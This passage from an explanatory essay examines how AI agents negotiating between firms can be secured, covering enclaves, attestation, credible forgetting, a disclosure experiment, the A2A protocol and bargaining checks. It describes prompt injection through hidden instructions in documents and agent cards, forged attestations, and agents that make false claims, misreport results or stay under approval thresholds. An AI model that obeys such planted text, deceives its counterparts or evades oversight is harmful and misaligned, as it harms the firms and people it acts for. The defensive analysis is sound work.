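The second term is what the budget saves. Stephenson and colleagues illustrate this with s = 0.6, where the buyer still gains on average until errors reach $600,000, compared with $400,000 without a budget. This large increase assumes the engineer could earn only a fifth of the method's value alone. If the engineer could earn half, s is 0.75, and the budget raises the tolerable error only from $250,000 to about $290,000.

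The budget also can't stop the agent from paying $750,000 for a method worth $100,000. In the bargaining games described earlier, software blocked every deal that would have lost an agent money, because it had the owner's exact limit. Here the right limit depends on the method, which only the agents have seen. A dishonest seller could also cause overpayment on purpose. If it hid instructions in its technical documents that took over the buyer's agent, it could get the whole budget every time.

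### How valuable a secret can the hardware protect?

For an enclave that may leak, Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several cloud companies. With five companies and a threshold of three, any three can rebuild the secret together, but two can't. Suppose k companies collude to steal a secret worth ω, are caught with probability q, and each lose C if they are. Stealing doesn't pay if

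(1 − q)ω/k ≤ qC

which means that ω can be at most kqC/(1 − q).

They put the chance of detecting a single breach at 0.5 per cent and assume that conspiracies are easier to notice, so q is 4.4 per cent for three companies. They take C to be $7.5 billion, the value of one company's entire enclave business. Secrets worth up to about $1 billion are then safe. An engineer with a more valuable secret could reveal only part of it.

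Stephenson and colleagues call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the answer depends heavily on them. If three breaches are no easier to detect together than separately, the ceiling falls to about $340 million. With a single company, it is $38 million. The ceiling applies to the total value of everything the colluders could steal at once, so a hundred secrets valued at $20 million each would be worth stealing. It doesn't apply to an outside thief, who has no $7.5 billion business to lose.

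### Agents that can forget

The manufacturer's agent learns a secret, uses it in one decision and then forgets it, which no human negotiator can do. A 2024 forerunner, *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, used this ability in a simulated marketplace where agents inspected information before buying and forgot whatever they didn't buy. Letting agents inspect the information first led to better results.

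Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, explore other uses of credible forgetting by imagining a pill that erases chosen memories and that other players can see someone take. The pill solves Arrow's problem without any bargaining inside an enclave. The buyer pays a deposit, inspects the information, and either keeps it or takes the pill and gets the deposit back. The buyer can also require the seller to forget, so that the seller can't sell the same information again. That would work for an agent that held the only copy, but not for an engineer who remembers the method. Forgetting is easy for software, since a language model retains nothing of a conversation unless something saves it. Attestation lets the other side check that the agreed program doesn't save it.

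Forgetting can also replace a promise about prices. Suppose a seller meets the same customer on two days, and the most the customer will pay is the same on both, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A seller with a memory charges 0.3 on the first day. On the second it charges 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. Customers see this coming, so only those with a limit of at least 0.6 buy on the first day, and those between 0.3 and 0.6 wait. The seller expects to earn

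0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45

A seller that visibly forgets its customers overnight charges 0.5 each day and earns 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Schlegel and Sun end their analysis there, but the customers' expected gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, a loss larger than what the seller gains by forgetting.

Threats lose their force too. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a mafia kills business owners who offer it too little, so that later victims will offer more. If the mafia can see that all the owners have forgotten the past, killing builds no reputation, and the mafia settles for low offers.

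However, honest agents also rely on memory to catch liars. If a seller's agent makes a false claim in an enclave and the deal falls through, the program deletes the claim along with everything else, and the agent can try it again on the next buyer. The two firms could agree that the program will release one fact after a failed deal, such as whether a claim failed a test, but then an honest seller would also reveal some information.

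### Do agents know when they are safe?

An enclave makes full disclosure the best strategy only if the agent is really inside it. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had reason to doubt that language models would use this protection, because in their earlier trial with the game Diplomacy, agents with sealed negotiations formed fewer and weaker alliances than agents without them.

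They then ran a simpler test. Ten models each acted as an inventor's agent for ten inventions. A buyer's agent asked for the full technical details, and the model replied once. In the first condition, they told the model in its prompt that there was no enclave and that messages might leak. In the second, they told it that it was in an enclave. In the third and fourth, they told it the same thing and also instructed it to call a tool that checked the attestation. The check passed in the third condition and failed in the fourth. They ran each combination of model, invention and condition five times, for a total of 2,000 replies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each reply from 0, for revealing nothing, to 1, for revealing every proprietary detail.

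| Model | No enclave | Enclave claimed | Claimed, check passes | Claimed, check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
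| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

On average, the agents treated a bare claim of security as almost as good as a passed check. The claim raised disclosure by 0.14, and the passed check added only 0.02. But the models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly reacted to the claim and disclosed more once the check passed, while GPT-5.2 revealed nearly everything on the claim alone.

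A failed check had a much more consistent effect. The prompts in the last two conditions were identical, and all ten models revealed less when the check failed. All ten also revealed less after a failed check than when they were told there was no enclave. This may be rational, since a failed check suggests that somebody has lied about the enclave.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash oddly became far more guarded after a passed check. At least half of their replies in that condition scored zero, but their averages were well above zero, so they seem to have revealed either a lot or nothing. Perhaps they often reported the result of the check and left the details for a second message, which the experiment didn't allow.

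Low scores are also hard to interpret. Every agent read in its prompt that real enclaves are imperfect and that it should weigh progress towards a deal against the risk of leaks, so an agent that withheld something after a check passed wasn't clearly wrong. The high scores in the first column are more worrying, because GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 revealed more than half of an invention's secrets after reading that their messages might leak. All ten models are now at least a generation old, and newer ones may be more careful.

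A hidden adversary could avoid a failed check by setting up an ordinary server, telling the agent that it was an enclave, and offering either no check or a fake one. Bottazzi and Park used a fake check. To save money, they ran no enclave, and the attestation tool returned a scripted answer. The agents couldn't detect this because they received only text stating that the attestation was valid.

So the agent should not make this decision. *RFC 9334*, which defines how attestation should work on the internet, separates the "verifier", which examines the evidence, from the "relying party", which acts on the result. The engineer's own software could be the verifier and send the method into the enclave only after checking the signature and fingerprint. Then an agent fooled by a fake enclave would have no secret to reveal. In a real enclave, the agent might still be too guarded, and a deal that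 should have happened would fail.

### True programs, false inputs

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that its inputs are true. An enclave would make an excellent broker for two firms that hide their price limits, since neither would have to trust a person with its limit. But either firm could still enter a false limit, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to the enclave too.

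Stephenson and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a seller can understate an invention but never overstate it. That is reasonable if the buyer's agent can test the invention inside the enclave, as it could with software. But if the invention is a cheaper way to make heating elements, the agent would have only the engineer's description and test results. It would need outside evidence, such as a signature from an independent laboratory, to know that the results were real.

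The program may also be harmful. Asad and colleagues point out that a chip will produce a valid attestation for software with a backdoor. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) adds that a fingerprint identifies good code only if someone has audited the source and can rebuild the same program from it. The fingerprint covers only what the chip measured at the start, so the attestation will still be valid if the engineer's agent later reads a planted instruction and obeys it.

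A further problem arises when a firm won't publish its agent's code, because the other firm can't tell what the code's fingerprint stands for. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a possible solution. A language model in an enclave reads the secret code, looks for backdoors and other weaknesses, and issues a score tied to the code's fingerprint. The other firm learns the score without seeing the code. But it has to rely on the auditing model, which a well-disguised program could fool, just as one might have fooled a careless reader in the Coin Game.

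Even a valid attestation of a good program may not show where a firm's data is going. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, in which a client verified a legitimate server but sent its data to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected real products, including the system Meta uses to process private WhatsApp messages.

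### Who hosts the machine, and who made the chip

The operator of a computer can't read an enclave's memory directly but can watch it from outside. The timing of the program's work and the pattern of its memory use can reveal something about the data. Engineers call such leaks side channels. AMD's notice *TDXRay* describes one set of these techniques as already known and outside what its product is designed to prevent. The operator can also switch the machine off, so a saboteur that hosted the negotiation could stop every deal. The program should secure the payment before it releases the method, in case the power fails in between.

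An attacker who can open the machine can do more. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 that extract secrets with a small device fitted between the computer and its memory. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues presented *DDRop*, which uses a cheap device to make the computer lose new data and keep using the old. They used it to forge attestations on Intel's version of the technology. Neither Intel nor AMD promises to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which respond to earlier physical attacks, both treat them as out of scope.

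All these devices need physical access, so the machine's location matters a great deal. If the manufacturer hosted the negotiation in its own office, the engineer should assume that the manufacturer could read everything. A guarded data centre owned by a third company is much safer, because an outsider would have to get in and the third company has less to gain from the method.

The maker's keys are a weakness that no guard can protect against. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, also from 2026, reports a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind an older AMD processor's attestation keys. Anyone with that secret could sign a report that an affected chip was running the agreed program when it was running one that saved every word. AMD has patched the flaw that the attack started from. As Asad and colleagues point out, a firm that uses an enclave replaces trust in many parties with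 trust in one.

Splitting the engineer's secret among five cloud companies doesn't remove this risk if all five use the same chips, because one flaw could expose every share. Chips from different makers would be safer if they didn't have the same weakness, but the recent attacks on memory suggest that they sometimes do. De Meulemeester and colleagues' device interfered with protected programs on both Intel and AMD machines.

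## Signed identities and structured messages in the A2A protocol

Sealed hardware can prove which program is running, but many agents will meet on ordinary servers on the open internet. There, the retailer's agent needs to identify whose agent it has reached and write messages that the other side's software can read. Computer scientists were designing standards for this long before language models.

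KQML, from the early 1990s, and FIPA ACL, from later that decade, labelled every message with its purpose, such as "ask", "inform" or "request". Both languages defined these labels by what the sender believed and wanted. In FIPA ACL, an agent should "inform" another agent of a claim only if it believes the claim and intends the other agent to believe it too. By that definition, the manufacturer's agent misused the language when it knowingly made a false claim about the heater's sales.

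Michael Wooldridge and Munindar Singh both objected in 1998 that an observer sees an agent's messages but not its beliefs, so it can't test whether the agent is using the language correctly. A rule that nobody can check restrains only agents that would have been honest anyway. Language models don't make this easier, because inspecting their weights doesn't reliably show what they believe.

Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. If the manufacturer's agent says that the heaters will arrive by 1 October, it commits the manufacturer to that date, and anyone who saw the message can check whether the heaters came. If it says that the heater sold very well, the manufacturer becomes answerable for that claim. In either case, an observer can record a breach without knowing what the agent believed. Someone still has to find out the true sales figures, and a breach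 must carry a penalty, such as the forfeited deposits described earlier.

The older languages relied on hand-written dictionaries of terms. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 agent protocols, describes them as often too rigid for open-ended use. Most newer protocols define the format of a message and leave its meaning to the language models at each end.

### How A2A works

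Agent2Agent, or A2A, is one of the best-known newer protocols. Google announced it in April 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, now governs it. More than 150 organisations supported A2A within a year, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*.

Version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without seeing each other's memory, plans or tools. This suits firms that would never show a competitor their agents' source code, but each agent then has to judge the other by its messages.

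An agent introduces itself with an agent card, a file that lists its name, description, web addresses, skills and the kinds of login it accepts. Another agent can find the card at a standard address on the firm's website, look it up in a catalogue or use an address that its owner has supplied. A2A has no standard catalogue, as Ghumare points out in *A2A v1.0* (2026), so each firm has to build or choose one.

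A message consists of parts, each containing text, a file, a link to a file or structured data such as a completed form. A message can start a task, which the remote agent moves through a fixed set of stages. A task is first "submitted" and then "working". It can pause at "input required" or "authorisation required", and it ends as "completed", "failed", "cancelled" or "rejected". The remote agent returns its results as separate files or data, called artifacts.

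Suppose the retailer's agent uses A2A to ask the manufacturer's agent for last winter's sales figures.

| Step | What happens | What A2A requires or recommends | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The retailer's agent downloads the manufacturer's card | The connection must use encryption, and the retailer's agent should check the website's certificate and a signature on the card | Whether the agent has the skills it lists |
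| Request | The retailer's agent asks for the figures | The manufacturer's server must check the retailer's login and apply its own access rules | Whether both agents understand the request in the same way |
| Question | The manufacturer's agent pauses the task and asks which regions to include | The reply must refer to a task that exists | Whether anything else is unclear |
| Approval | The figures are confidential, so the agent pauses again and asks for authorisation | The agent must normally explain what it needs | Whether the person who approves understands the request |
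| Completion | The agent returns a report and marks the task "completed" | The report must follow the standard format | Whether the figures are true |

Even "completed" is only how the manufacturer's agent describes its own work. If 20 per cent of the heater stock sold and the agent reports 80 per cent, the exchange still meets every requirement of the protocol.

Yuan and colleagues point out that such protocols can deliver the request "Book a flight to Springfield" perfectly without settling which Springfield the sender means. They conclude that current protocols offer little support for clarifying meaning. A2A does offer some, because an agent can pause a task to ask a question. In one example from the specification, an agent asks where a customer wants to fly from and to. But an agent asks only if it notices that something is missing, and neither of the heater firms' agents noticed a problem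 with "deadline".

A2A also leaves weak evidence for later disputes. The remote agent decides which messages to keep in a task's history, so the retailer should save its own copy of any important claim. But that copy doesn't prove to anyone else who wrote the message, because the standard message format has no field for a signature and encryption only protects the message in transit. Two ordinary A2A messages therefore couldn't expose equivocation the way the signed delivery dates did in the earlier example, although firms could agree on an extension that adds signatures.

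### What a signed card proves

The specification does define signatures for agent cards:

1. The manufacturer's software puts the card into a standard form, with its entries in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that the same content always produces the same text.
2. It signs this text with a private key and attaches the signature to the card, along with a label identifying the key.
3. The retailer's software removes the signature from the card it has received, puts the rest into the standard form, obtains the matching public key and checks the signature.

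The check fails if anyone has changed even one letter of the manufacturer's address. Without this check, someone could alter the card to redirect the retailer's requests to another server, remove a login requirement or add skills that the agent doesn't have. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide to one toolkit for building agents, explains this danger but treats both signing and checking as optional, so customers may never check a card that a manufacturer has signed.

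A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed this exact card. But anyone can create a key, and a card can link to the key used to check it. The retailer therefore needs another reason to believe the key belongs to the manufacturer, such as a list of keys it already trusts. Ghumare adds that, after checking a signature, a firm still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind it.

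Even a signature from the right organisation doesn't make the card's claims true. If the manufacturer signs a card promising "accurate sales data", the signature proves only that the manufacturer made the promise. Like an attestation, the signature also stays valid if an outsider later takes over the agent. Signatures help buyers recognise a seller they have dealt with before, which makes a good reputation harder to steal, but they don't stop a seller with a bad reputation from starting again with a new name and key.

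### Adding the rules of bargaining

A2A can carry an offer without checking that it makes sense. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose sending offers as forms that software can check. Each form states the task, the turn number, the share of each good that the sender wants and the last turn on which the agents can agree. A program between the two agents compares every form with a set of fixed rules, or invariants, before passing it on. These are the rules for haggling:

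- Each offer's turn number must be one higher than that of the previous message.
- For each good, the shares that the two agents claim in their latest proposals must not add up to more than 100 per cent.
- An agent must not make its own terms worse two turns in a row without giving a reason.
- The last turn must stay the same throughout the negotiation.

Suppose the heater firms have set turn 6 as the last. On turn 5, the manufacturer's agent sends an offer that lists turn 8 as the last. The program finds the mismatch, sets the task to "input required" and returns the offer to the manufacturer's agent with an error message. The retailer's agent never receives the offer. The manufacturer's agent can then change the number to 6 and resend it. Nobody has to decide whether the change was deliberate, because the offer breaks the rule either way.

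The rule about shares seems to contain a mistake. If the retailer's agent claims 80 per cent of a good, the manufacturer's agent can claim at most the 20 per cent already on offer, so it can't bargain for more. Albayaydh and Zhao probably meant that the two sides' shares within a single offer must not exceed 100 per cent. A program would enforce the faulty rule as strictly as the correct one, so firms should test such rules before relying on them.

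Albayaydh and Zhao tested the idea with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. Pairs of agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each. In the basic version, one agent valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other agent had the reverse preference. Their combined value was 400 if each got all of its preferred good, and 300, or 75 per cent of that maximum, if they split both goods evenly. Each row of the table covers 30 games.

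| Model | How the agents negotiated | Games with a deal | Average efficiency of deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Forms, no checking | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Forms, with checking | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Forms, no checking | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
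| Llama 4 Scout | Forms, with checking | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The forms helped Llama 4 Scout find better deals, but checking them added little. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasise that checking made results more consistent for both models. The drop in variation is probably real for Llama 3.1, but for Llama 4 Scout it is small enough to be due to chance. The increase in the number of deals is also doubtful. The researchers read Llama 3.1's three failed conversations and found that two had ended in agreements their scoring software had missed.

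The experiment is weak evidence about liars, because the agents had no instructions to cheat and Albayaydh and Zhao don't report how often the program rejected a message. They acknowledge that the program can't detect manipulation in ordinary language that breaks none of the rules. For example, the manufacturer's agent could still write "the heater sold very well" beside a valid offer.

They also tested an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding honestly is the best choice because the winner's own bid doesn't affect the price. To stop bidders from changing their bids after seeing others, each one first submits a fingerprint of its bid combined with a random number. It later reveals both, and a changed bid wouldn't match the fingerprint.

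Three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, and the one that valued it at 90 won all 30 auctions run with each model. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was always 90. Llama 3.1's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100, and only one was 90. These errors cost the winner nothing, because any bid above 65 won the item for 65. But if another agent had bid 80, a bid of 75 would have lost an item worth 90. Rules that reward honest bidding don't guarantee it when an agent fails to work out what is in its own interest.

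### Signed permissions and payments

A signed card shows what an agent offers, but not what its owner has authorised. *Agent Trust Negotiation* (Somoza, 2026) proposes that agents exchange more signed documents before they start work. It is one person's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and was due to expire on 30 November 2026. Each agent presents a list of what it will and won't do, a chain of authorisations leading back to its owner, and evidence about its software. The two agents then adopt the stricter limit on every point and sign a receipt. In Somoza's example, one agent asks to read, list and search public and internal data, at up to 1,000 requests a minute. The other allows only reading and listing public data, at up to 500 requests a minute, so they agree on those limits.

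Each permission also includes a fingerprint of its definition. Agents must treat permissions with different definitions as different, even if they share a name. A similar rule for delivery terms could have exposed the two meanings of "deadline" if both firms had written down their definitions. Schwartz (2026), an engineer, objected that the first version was much more complicated than standard website authentication and that its benefit was unclear. Somoza simplified how agents find each other's documents but kept the extra signatures so that auditors could check saved copies long after a connection had closed.

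Payments have a separate protocol, AP2, which Google developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. It authorises agents' purchases through signed "mandates", according to *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). Suppose the retailer signs a mandate that lets its agent spend up to $600,000 on heaters from this manufacturer. A payment company that checked the mandate could refuse an order for $700,000 or a payment to anyone else. But an order for 8,000 heaters at $75 each would cost $600,000, so it would go through even though the sales figures behind it were false.

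### When the text is the attack

Ghumare describes two attacks that use agent cards, both identified by security researchers. In one, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. A retailer can detect the copy by checking the signature against a key it already trusts. In the other, the card's author hides instructions for the reader's model in the descriptions or examples, as a sender can in a message. A signature doesn't help here, because it shows only that the card contains what its author wrote.

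Ghumare recommends treating every card as untrusted input. For example, ordinary software could read the address and login details, so that the language model sees only the parts it needs. That would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the model still has to read some of what the other side writes.

It is unclear how often such attacks would succeed against A2A agents. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier security studies of A2A, describes one set of proposed improvements as largely conceptual, and concludes that the protocol needs more practical testing. The paper's own experiment tested MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools, so it doesn't measure how often attacks on A2A succeed.

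Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, simulated a market in which some agents acted for customers and others for businesses. The customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, asked questions, received proposals and paid. The researchers tested manipulation through false credentials, persuasion and injected instructions, and report vulnerabilities across models. Signed identities would not prevent all of this, because a real restaurant can sign its card and still claim an award it never won. An award signed by the organisation that gave it would be better evidence, but only if customers' agents ignored unsigned ones.

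A business could also gain an unfair advantage without lying, by replying before its competitors. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. A customer's software might reduce this bias by waiting for several proposals and showing them to the agent together, in random order. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have less of this bias.

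### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

If an agent can do little damage, its owner may not need to detect every lie. Somoza acknowledges that signed documents provide evidence of a broken promise but can't prevent one. For high-stakes uses, the draft therefore also requires a safeguard, such as a program that blocks any action outside the agreed limits. Like the software that blocked loss-making deals in the bargaining games, this program can compare a payment with a limit without reading any messages, so injected instructions can't affect its decision.

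The limits have to cover totals as well as single actions. If an agent can spend up to $10,000 per order without approval, an attacker who controls it could place 50 orders of $9,900 and spend $495,000. A daily limit of $30,000 would stop the attacker after the third order.

Spending limits don't protect secrets. Suppose the retailer's agent has been told it can pay up to $90 per heater, and a planted instruction gets it to reveal this. If the manufacturer then raises its price from $75 to $90, an order of 8,000 heaters costs the retailer an extra $120,000, although every payment is within the limit. The retailer could keep the $90 limit in the checking program and give the language model only a lower target price. The model would then have no exact limit to reveal, though it might estimate the limit from the deals the program blocked.

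Human approval can catch some of what fixed limits miss. A2A supports it through the "authorisation required" stage. Ghumare notes that entering this stage authorises nothing, and that an agent must not assume approval for one action covers later ones. Agents can also pass a request up through a chain of other agents until it reaches a person. That person may then be relying on an explanation rewritten by several agents, any of which could be compromised.

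Approval also takes time. Someone who spends two minutes on each of 200 requests a day needs six hours and 40 minutes, and will be tempted to approve some without reading them. Firms can require approval only for the most harmful or unusual actions, but an adversary that knows the rule can try to stay below the threshold for review.

A careful person can still approve a bad deal. The retailer's manager would have seen an order for 8,000 heaters at an acceptable price, a signed card from a real manufacturer and a report of strong sales. Without till records from the other shops, nothing in that request would have looked wrong.
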